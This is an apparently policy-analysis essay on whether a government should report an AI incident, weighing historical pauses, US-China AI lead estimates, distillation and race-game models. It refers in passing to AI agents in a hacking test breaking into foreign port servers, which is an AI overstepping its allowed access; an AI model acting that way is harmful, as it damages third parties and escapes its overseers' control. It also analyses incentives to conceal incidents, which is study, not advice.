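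The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing first, on 31 March 1958, having just finished a large series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 180 monitoring stations could detect all but fairly small explosions. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a treaty were to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same.

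All three countries then hurried to test what they could. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing at the end of September, held its last test on 3 November. None of the three tested again for almost three years, though France, which had made no promise to stop, exploded its first bomb in 1960.

Castle Bravo made fallout a public issue, and later tests kept public attention on it. But the moratorium came four years and eight months after the accident, and by then the governments had also finished their test series, found a plausible way to detect cheating and agreed to stop together. The accident alone was not enough to make Eisenhower accept a halt. American secrecy did not prevent one either, because the Japanese fishermen had brought the evidence home with them.

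The moratorium ended much as its opponents had feared. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It held more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. Soviet scientists must have been preparing while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first of these tests but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

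In a speech on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy said that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and he ruled out another "uninspected moratorium". The following year the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where others could detect them fairly easily, but allowed them underground. An AI training run would be more like an underground test, because it happens inside a building and releases nothing that a foreign monitoring station could measure.

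### The 2014 pause on virus research

The US government reacted much faster in 2014, when its laboratories disclosed several accidents within a few weeks. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July the government disclosed that workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom near Washington. The CDC also admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with a deadly strain and sent it to another laboratory. Some CDC staff had known for six weeks before the agency's leaders heard. None of the accidents is known to have made anyone ill. The CDC closed the two laboratories involved in its own accidents and stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories.

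On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It also asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. The announcement cited the recent accidents, although none of them involved an experiment of that kind.

Scientists had been arguing about this research since 2011, when two teams made a deadly bird flu able to spread between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such experiments for a year in 2012, and more critics organised after the accidents of 2014. The research was therefore already controversial when the accidents drew attention to laboratory safety, and the government stopped it instead of the routine work that had gone wrong.

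This should worry the official in A. If A's company admitted that a hacking test had gone wrong, legislators might respond by stopping something they already disliked, such as the training of larger models. Fixing the test environment would then not end the pause.

The virus pause lasted until December 2017. According to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, it halted 21 projects, ten of which resumed under exceptions. The government lifted the pause only after writing a new procedure for reviewing individual projects. The pause applied only to American public funding, so laboratories abroad could continue using their own funding. But few people in Washington saw bird flu research as a race against other countries.

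### What happened after other disasters

International agreements have followed only some disasters. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US government investigated openly and tightened its rules. Other countries sent observers and changed their training and emergency plans, but negotiated no treaty, because hardly any radiation had escaped and none had harmed a neighbouring country. American regulators approved no new reactor for construction until 2012, although orders had been falling before the accident. An admitted incident can therefore contribute to a long slowdown even if no one orders a pause.

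After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on the notification convention and a second one on assistance, partly because the accident had harmed many countries and the source of the radiation was clear. It also helped that the IAEA already had the experts and lawyers to draft a treaty, and that both Cold War blocs belonged to it.

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, but internationally it led only to a non-binding action plan. Some governments acted on their own. Within days, Germany shut its seven oldest reactors for what it called a three-month moratorium and never allowed them to restart. A government that reports an incident may therefore prompt a halt abroad as well as at home.

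The Montreal Protocol, the agreement that came closest to ending an industry's activity, followed a scientific discovery. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol in 1987, which led them to phase out the chemicals responsible. The United Nations had been preparing for years, and the chemical company DuPont, which had long opposed regulation, had alternatives to sell. By contrast, after COVID-19, whose origin governments disputed, they took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the United States did not join.

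In these cases, governments reached agreement more easily when the harm crossed borders, its cause was clear, and the major powers wanted similar things. It also helped to have an institution and a workable remedy ready beforehand. These conditions overlap, and it is easy to judge them present or absent once the outcome is known, so they are more useful for preparation than for prediction. The port break-in clearly meets only the first condition. B might need A's logs to establish the cause, A and B are racing each other, and no AI institution compares with the IAEA. A's companies also have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes that would let them earn the same money while they paused model development.

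### Who could stop, and what had to happen before they restarted

The fastest halts happened when someone could stop a particular piece of work without a rival's consent. An AI company can interrupt its own training run, and the White House could withhold its own research money. A halt to all frontier training in the United States would affect several competing companies, and the government would need a new law or an untested use of its existing powers to impose it.

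Rivalry made governments much less willing to stop alone. Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests only when the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. The Soviet Union did stop alone in March 1958, but it had just completed a test series, and it resumed six months later because the Americans and the British had carried on testing. The governments that halted virus research and power stations weren't afraid that a rival would overtake them during the pause.

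How long a halt lasted depended largely on what had to happen before it could end.

| Halt | What ended it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | The company fixed the flaws that its tests had found | 11 days |
| US order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | The government was satisfied after talks with the company | 18 days |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union resumed testing | 34 months |
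| US funding pause on virus research, 2014–17 | The government adopted a new review procedure | 38 months |
| Germany's seven oldest reactors, 2011 | Nothing | Permanent |

A small chance of a long national halt can therefore matter more than a large chance of a short company pause. An even chance of a two-week pause reduced A's expected lead by 0.2 months, whereas a 2 per cent chance of a halt as long as the one on virus research would reduce it by 0.02 × 38 × 0.8, or about 0.6 months. An official could reasonably ignore the short pauses of 2026 and worry about the rare long one, though these cases don't establish whether 2 per cent is the right figure.

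Admitting an accident did not lead any government in these cases to halt its whole national programme while its main rival carried on. But there are few cases, and the worst ones may have been concealed. For a break-in as mild as the one at the port, the events of 2026 suggest that the company would suspend its hacking tests for a few weeks, probably before the ministry had decided whether to write to B.

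## Whether a pause would give the lead to a rival

A few weeks without hacking tests would hardly change A's position in the race, but the official fears a longer national halt. Bessent expressed the American version of this fear on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

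He may be right about China, but a pause gives up the lead only if it lasts longer than China needs to catch up. How long China needs depends on how far behind it is and how much of its progress comes from American models.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every top-scoring model since 2023, and Chinese companies have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, so an official who relied on the average could badly misjudge the lead at a particular moment.

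Edwards and Emberson, two of the institute's researchers, found a shorter gap in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026). They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include most of the best Chinese models but also some American ones, so the gap they found isn't a measure of China alone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Cyber tasks are the most relevant to the port break-in, but a country can be close behind in hacking and much further behind in mathematics.

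The size of the American lead also depends on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent commentator scaling01 (2026) measured how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 was behind the American frontier just after its launch in July. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short programming tasks, and Kimi K3 is strong at programming. If past trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's.

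These figures measure how long ago the best American model was about as good as the best Chinese model is now. For a pause, the more relevant measure is how long China would take to match the best existing American model. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and expected them to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch. On the same trend lines, the gap by the first measure was only about six months.

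Most estimates from the end of 2026 are near Epoch's average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* gives a gap of about six months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half. Some of these figures may come from the same index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

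### What release dates hide

Most of these estimates date a model from its public release. Chinese companies seem to release their best models quickly, but American companies often keep theirs to themselves for months. For example, scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. To account for this difference, a ChinaTalk analysis from late 2026 adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to about nine months.

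Release dates would be especially misleading during a pause, and legislators in A would see only the releases. If A's companies kept training but stopped releasing models, A's lead would appear to shrink every month even though it hadn't changed. If they stopped training but released models they had already finished, the lead would appear to hold while B was catching up.

### How drafting works

"Drafting" comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. ChinaTalk uses the word for everything a Chinese company gains from being second. The best-known method is *distillation*, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Companies often distill their own models, but American companies object when others distill theirs without permission.

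Distillation saves a company much of the computing power that reinforcement learning requires. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard task many times before it finds a method that works. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In distillation, a company trains its model on the successful answers that another model has already found. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. That experiment shows that the method works, but not how much Chinese companies have gained from American models. Chinese companies have tried to distil those models. Anthropic reported in September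 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Followers can also benefit without using a rival's model. ChinaTalk notes that American companies pay high prices for new training data and practice environments, which suppliers often sell for far less a few months later. Research ideas also spread through blog posts, gossip and espionage. Sometimes followers need only know that something is possible. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information.

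### From computing power to months of lead

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has estimated how much of the gap China closes by distillation. As ChinaTalk explains, the estimate starts from computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how models have improved with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The institute used limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch observes.

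Sixteen is four doublings, so this estimate treats each doubling of computing power as worth about 3.25 months. If the same value holds for other ratios, then

lead from computing power alone, in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio)

The ratio is uncertain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent. That is a ratio of about 5.3 between the countries, rather than between their top companies. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American companies' advantage at 10 to 100 times.

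| US advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone (months) | Lead if distillation recovers half (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| 16 times | 13 | 6.5 |
| 100 times | 21.6 | 10.8 |

The lead time gained from each doubling of computing power is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treated a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, rather than the 10.8 months in the table. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls 16-fold a year by one method and 60-fold by another. At those rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would reach the same level 12 months or about 8 months later, respectively. However, the models behind those estimates may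 have learned from stronger ones, so the figures could already include some of the benefit of following a leader.

ChinaTalk's two adjustments also don't quite match the 13-month figure. If the true lead is nine months and distillation has shortened it by 6.5, the lead without distillation would be 15.5 months, or longer if other kinds of drafting help China as much as ChinaTalk suspects. A discrepancy of a few months doesn't refute estimates this rough, but they are also too rough to support a precise forecast.

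### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk uses these figures to ask what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down on its own. It examines two policies, both milder than the complete halt the official fears.

Under the first, the government limits what companies can put into development, such as their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing power the last one did. If American companies gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16 times to 8, and the lead from computing power alone would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still recovered half of that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. Giving up three-quarters of their computing power would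 leave a little over three months.

The companies could still use the computing power they took out of development. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose moving resources away from automated research only when that research exceeds a risk threshold. Companies would then use those resources to run and apply existing models or to make further automation safer. The researchers think capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

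The second policy makes companies test finished models for longer before releasing them. Suppose drafting saves China six months and American companies delay every release by six months. Chinese companies would then wait six months longer for each new model to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen, although China would appear to have caught up because the best public American model would be older. American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. The delay would not stop spies from stealing an unreleased model.

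ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI on its own and keep its lead. This gives the official some reassurance about a slowdown or a delayed release, but less about a pause in training, because A's companies would then have no unreleased models better than their public ones.

### What China could do alone

The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. Ámbito's *China depende cada vez más de copiar la inteligencia artificial estadounidense* says that if the United States slowed down, Chinese laboratories would too. But Chinese companies have their own chips and engineers, so unlike a skier behind a stopped boat, they could keep going.

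In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan described distillation as one of several ways Chinese companies cope with a shortage of computing power. They also work harder than American companies to use their chips efficiently. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. ChinaTalk accepts that China has produced important innovations but doubts that they explain the country's position, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and can also adopt Chinese ideas.

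Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the original. A long American pause would test this view, because Chinese companies would eventually run out of better models to copy.

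American policy may lengthen the lead in the meantime. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. This remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint. If Moonshot loses that access completely, it expects to go a year or more between major releases instead of six months, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The next flagship model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could slip into 2027.

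The formula predicts a much smaller effect. Losing a quarter of its computing power would set China back by 3.25 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.75), or about 1.3 months. Moonshot may be unusually exposed. Triolo said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. But if Moonshot's fears are a good guide to the effects of losing computing power, the formula also understates what American companies would lose by giving some up.

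### How long a lead would last

To find out how long a complete halt A could survive, the official can divide the lead by the rival's rate of catching up:

months until the rival draws level = L ÷ r

L is the lead in months and r is the same rate as before. If the lead is seven months, B catches up after 7 ÷ 0.8 = 8.75 months when r = 0.8, and after 17.5 months when r = 0.4.

| Lead at the start | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.4 |
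|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 months | 7 | 8.75 | 17.5 |
| 9 months | 9 | 11.25 | 22.5 |

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage from Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead. This limit corresponds to r = 1 and assumes that Chinese companies would progress just as quickly without new American models.

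Over a long pause, r is probably lower. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that Chinese companies would reach any given level 13 months after the Americans if they couldn't distil. If they had to cover a seven-month gap in that time, r would be 7 ÷ 13, or about 0.54. Trend lines drawn by scaling01 give a similar rate of 0.55, based on a backward-looking gap of 6.1 months and a forward-looking gap of 11. The match may be partly luck, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

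Over a short pause, r could be close to 1. The American models already on sale would still be ahead of the Chinese ones, so Chinese companies could keep learning from them. The lack of new American models would slow Chinese companies only as they approached the American level. Drafting therefore makes it hard for B to overtake A but does little to stop B from gaining a month or two. For the three-month pause in the official's calculation, an r of 0.8 remains a reasonable guess. It would leave A with 4.6 months of a seven-month lead.

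If American companies managed to stop all distillation, their lead would grow to 13 months on the institute's figures, but they would lose it faster during a pause. Chinese companies would no longer depend on American outputs, so an American pause wouldn't slow them, and r would rise to 1. They would draw level after 13 months, as before. A shorter pause would still be safer for the United States than if distillation continued, because it would start with a longer lead.

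All of this assumes steady progress. If AI systems begin to do most AI research themselves, a country that keeps going could accelerate, and a rival that pauses for a month could lose more than a month of its lead. The most important skill for this is agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision, and it is where China is closest to the United States. ChinaTalk notes that it is also where China appears to have relied most on American models. MiniMax, a Chinese company whose distillation campaign focused on agentic coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February.

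The calculation is different if A is the follower. If China paused for three months after an incident of its own, it would fall further behind, but its companies could probably recover some of the lost time by learning from the American models released in the meantime. The leader can't recover time this way. Some Chinese companies might not survive the pause, however. Mint reports that China's smaller AI companies are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money.

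### One company's pause

The company pauses of 2026 were far too short to use up a seven-month lead. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, or 25 days in total. If every American company had stopped for that long, and China had closed 0.8 days of the gap for each day of the pause, the lead would have shrunk by 20 days out of about 210. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would have shortened it by about 34 days.

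The actual loss was probably smaller still, because a country's lead depends on its best model, whoever builds it. In November, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. scaling01 found in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on this index had followed almost the same path for some time, so either company could pause for a few months without much effect on the American lead.

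A flaw that several companies shared could make them all stop at once. Even then, a company that stopped only the affected work could use the chips it freed for other experiments.

### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad and killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The United States was racing the Soviet Union to land people on the Moon, and NASA did not fly another crew for more than 20 months. The United States still won the race when Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

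The Soviet Union lost much of the time it might have gained from the American pause. In April 1967 its new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, crashed after its parachute failed, killing the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov. No Soviet crew flew again for 18 months. Each country stopped because its own spacecraft was unsafe to fly, not because they had agreed to stop together, as they had in the nuclear test moratorium.

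NASA also kept working during the pause. Engineers gave the cabin a hatch that the crew could open quickly and replaced much of the flammable material inside. Between November 1967 and April 1968, NASA launched three Apollo missions without crews, including the first flight of the Saturn V rocket. The lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, was behind schedule anyway, so the pause in crewed flights delayed the landing by less than 20 months, perhaps much less. Some Apollo veterans have since argued that without the redesign the programme might have failed later, with worse consequences.

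The Apollo 1 fire probably had little effect on who won the race to the Moon. The Soviet leadership didn't commit to a Moon landing until three years after Kennedy announced the American goal, and its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights, the first of them in February 1969. Even if Soyuz 1 had landed safely, the Soviet Union would have had no rocket that could take people to the Moon's surface. The United States could pause for a long time without losing the race because the pause did nothing to remove that obstacle. For China in 2026, the nearest equivalent is the shortage of advanced chips, which slows Chinese companies but hasn't kept them from following closely.

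### The Comet

Britain lost its lead in jet airliners after a pause. The de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first jet to carry paying passengers. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets, then resumed flights in March after dozens of modifications, although investigators had not found the cause. Sixteen days after flights resumed, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew permission for Comets to carry passengers.

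Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights until the metal cracked. They concluded that metal fatigue had destroyed the aircraft. De Havilland needed a stronger design, and passengers did not fly on a Comet again until October 1958, four and a half years after the second crash. That month the Comet 4 became the first jet to carry passengers across the Atlantic. Boeing's 707 followed about three weeks later and soon dominated the market. Boeing sold several hundred to airlines, while de Havilland built fewer than 80 of the Comet 4 and its variants.

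The pause clearly hurt the Comet. Pan American, the leading American international airline, had ordered a longer version in 1952 but never received it. In October 1955, while the Comet was still out of service, the airline ordered 45 American jets. Competitors could also learn from the British inquiry, which published its findings that year.

But Boeing had already decided to build its prototype when the first Comet carried passengers, and it flew the prototype three months after the Naples crash. The 707 held roughly twice as many people as the Comet 4 and was faster. Boeing also spread some of its costs over a military tanker it was developing from the same prototype. Without the grounding, de Havilland would have sold more aircraft in the mid-1950s and might have had the money for a larger one, but it would still have faced a better competitor by 1958.

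Secrecy could not have prevented the pause either, because no airline could keep flying an aircraft that broke up in flight. Britain lost so much partly because it had no other large jet ready to replace the Comet. Vickers, another British manufacturer, was building one, but the government cancelled it in November 1955, before the prototype had flown.

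## How the perceived lead and the fear of slowing first affect reporting

An official deciding whether to report an incident acts on the lead their government thinks it has, which may differ from any measured lead. In November, for example, Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in AI chips, Reuters reports, while its models were only months behind on test scores. A government that believes it is far ahead can pause without falling behind, but it also has the most to lose from a pause that goes on too long, because it could lose that lead.

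Some evidence suggests that confidence in its lead makes a state more willing to talk to a rival about AI. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that Trump's belief in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve AI talks with China. But holding talks doesn't slow either country's AI development, and Trump has been equally confident about the lead while rejecting restraint.

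Some Chinese observers think Washington instead seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* The article suggests that a small lead might have this effect in AI because Chinese companies would catch up faster if Washington made companies pass a review before releasing their most powerful models and Beijing didn't do the same. If both patterns apply to reporting, a confident leader might report an incident because it can absorb the consequences, while a worried one might report only if it expected its rival to accept the same restraint.

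Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. He said this complicates talks on cooperation. It also gives Beijing a reason to continue developing AI during an American pause and to keep quiet about its own incidents.

### Four positions in the race

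Suppose a break-in like the one at the port could happen in either country, and reporting it might again lead to a three-month pause that sets a leading country back 2.4 months.

A *clear leader*, 12 months ahead, would still be 9.6 months ahead afterwards, so it could warn its rival and explain that the intrusion was not an attack. Its models are the most capable, so it will probably meet new dangers first and have more to report than anyone else. It has more to fear from a halt with no clear end. At the same rate of catching up, a halt as long as the one on virus research would erase a lead more than twice as long.

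A *narrow leader*, two months ahead, would fall behind during the same pause, so it has the strongest reason to say nothing, unless its rival is likely to find the traffic anyway or would agree to stop too.

A *close follower*, two months behind, would be about five months behind if it paused alone, although it could recover some of the lost time by drafting. It can also wait, because the leader's slightly more capable models may well fail in similar ways, and then the leader will have to make the embarrassing admission. However, a follower that expects to fall further behind, perhaps because of new chip controls, might report its own incident to argue for a pause that binds both countries.

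A *distant follower*, 18 months behind the leader, has little to lose in the race by reporting an incident, since a three-month pause wouldn't change who leads. Reporting might bring it technical help, but foreign customers might stop buying its models, and the leader might cite the incident as a reason for tighter chip controls.

The terms of a pause that binds both countries would matter a great deal to the follower. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B. If both stop all training for six months, A keeps its six-month lead. If they agree instead that nobody may build anything better than A's best existing model, A has to stop at once while B keeps going. If B closes the gap by 0.8 months each month, A's lead shrinks to 1.2 months after six months. The follower would therefore prefer a ceiling and the leader a complete halt, so they could still disagree about the terms even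 if an incident convinced both of the danger.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study another possible bargain, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when being first is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The leader has little reason to offer anything to a distant follower, which can't threaten to overtake it, and a very close follower may prefer to try to win. Their work isn't about incidents, but it suggests that a report is most likely to lead to a bargain when the follower is some way behind but could still win.

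### Racing to the precipice

Formal models of technology races also describe how a lead affects the effort competitors put into safety. They don't include incident reports, so any conclusion about reporting is an inference from them.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

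A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning like that is worth s − Δ to the follower, because its AI would work only with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e) × s, which means that the leader can safely choose

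s = Δ ÷ e

or total safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower could draw level by cutting its safety to 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing. If the lead were 0.5, the leader could take every precaution. If the lead stayed at 0.2 and enmity rose to 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2.

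We could treat a report as another precaution that may slow the leader down. A larger lead would then make reporting easier to accept, and greater hostility would make it harder. The comparison is loose, because precautions directly reduce the chance that the leader's own AI will cause a disaster, whereas much of the benefit of a report goes to the rival. The model also doesn't measure leads in months, so an official can't use it to work out how large a lead is enough.

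Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capabilities take risks when they are weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Shared knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge in the middle column of the table. In the right-hand column, where capabilities vary less and the teams are less hostile, shared knowledge is safer. In both columns, teams are safest when they don't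 know anyone's capabilities, including their own.

### When capabilities are private

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but let luck play a part. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × d))

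where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how *decisive* the race is. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20. Races probably become more decisive as the finish approaches and researchers understand what they still have to do. They also usually become more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

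If capabilities are private, a state knows its own but can only guess at its rival's. Strong states then choose more safety because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones cut corners. If capabilities are public, even a strong state cuts corners when its rival is close. Making capabilities public can therefore help if two states learn that they are far apart and compete less, or harm if they learn that they are nearly level and abandon caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, which in their main example means that m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6.

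They illustrate this with two programmes. The Soviet Union revealed its capability when it launched Sputnik in 1957. Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then hurried the American satellite programme, which put a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and no rival started a race in response.

Their results suggest that the port report could have opposite effects depending on the lead. It would show B that A has agents that can get into foreign servers. If A was far ahead, B might compete less. If A was narrowly ahead and the finish was near, both might cut corners, and A's silence could then be safer for everyone. But this inference leaves out much of what B would learn. A real report might also show B that its own precautions were weaker than it thought, whereas the states in the model already know exactly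 how their precautions affect the chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, as the port agents might have done long before anybody won. Both states then take less care, because a state that slows down to test its system properly still suffers the full setback in the race but can no longer ensure safety on its own. The model takes what states know as given, and the researchers left voluntary disclosure, which is the choice the official faces, to future work.

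A large lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states use a risky technology before learning how to reduce the risk. It finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a larger gap increases the danger when hostility is high. A distant and very hostile follower may therefore take more risks than a close one and have more incidents to hide.

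### The fear of slowing first

In these models, each competitor chooses how careful to be. The official also has to guess whether B would slow down if A did. That depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes, as two simple games show. The tables list A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each country does better by racing whatever the other does:

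| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

In the *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, each country would slow if it was sure of the other:

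| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows and to race if B races. If p is the chance that B will slow, slowing is worth 4p + 1 × (1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2 × (1 − p). Slowing is better if p is above one half.

That threshold depends heavily on the lead. A clear leader loses little by slowing alone, so suppose that outcome is worth 1.8 to A instead of 1. A should then slow if it sees more than a 17 per cent chance that B will do the same. A narrow leader might lose the race by slowing alone. If that outcome is worth −2, A should slow only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will too. The fear of slowing first can therefore keep two governments from slowing down even when both want to, and it is greatest when the race is close.

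Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't could fit either game. He might want a joint pause but doubt that China would join, or he might want to keep racing even if it did. Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma. We can't be sure without knowing how the two governments would respond to an offer of a joint pause that each could verify.

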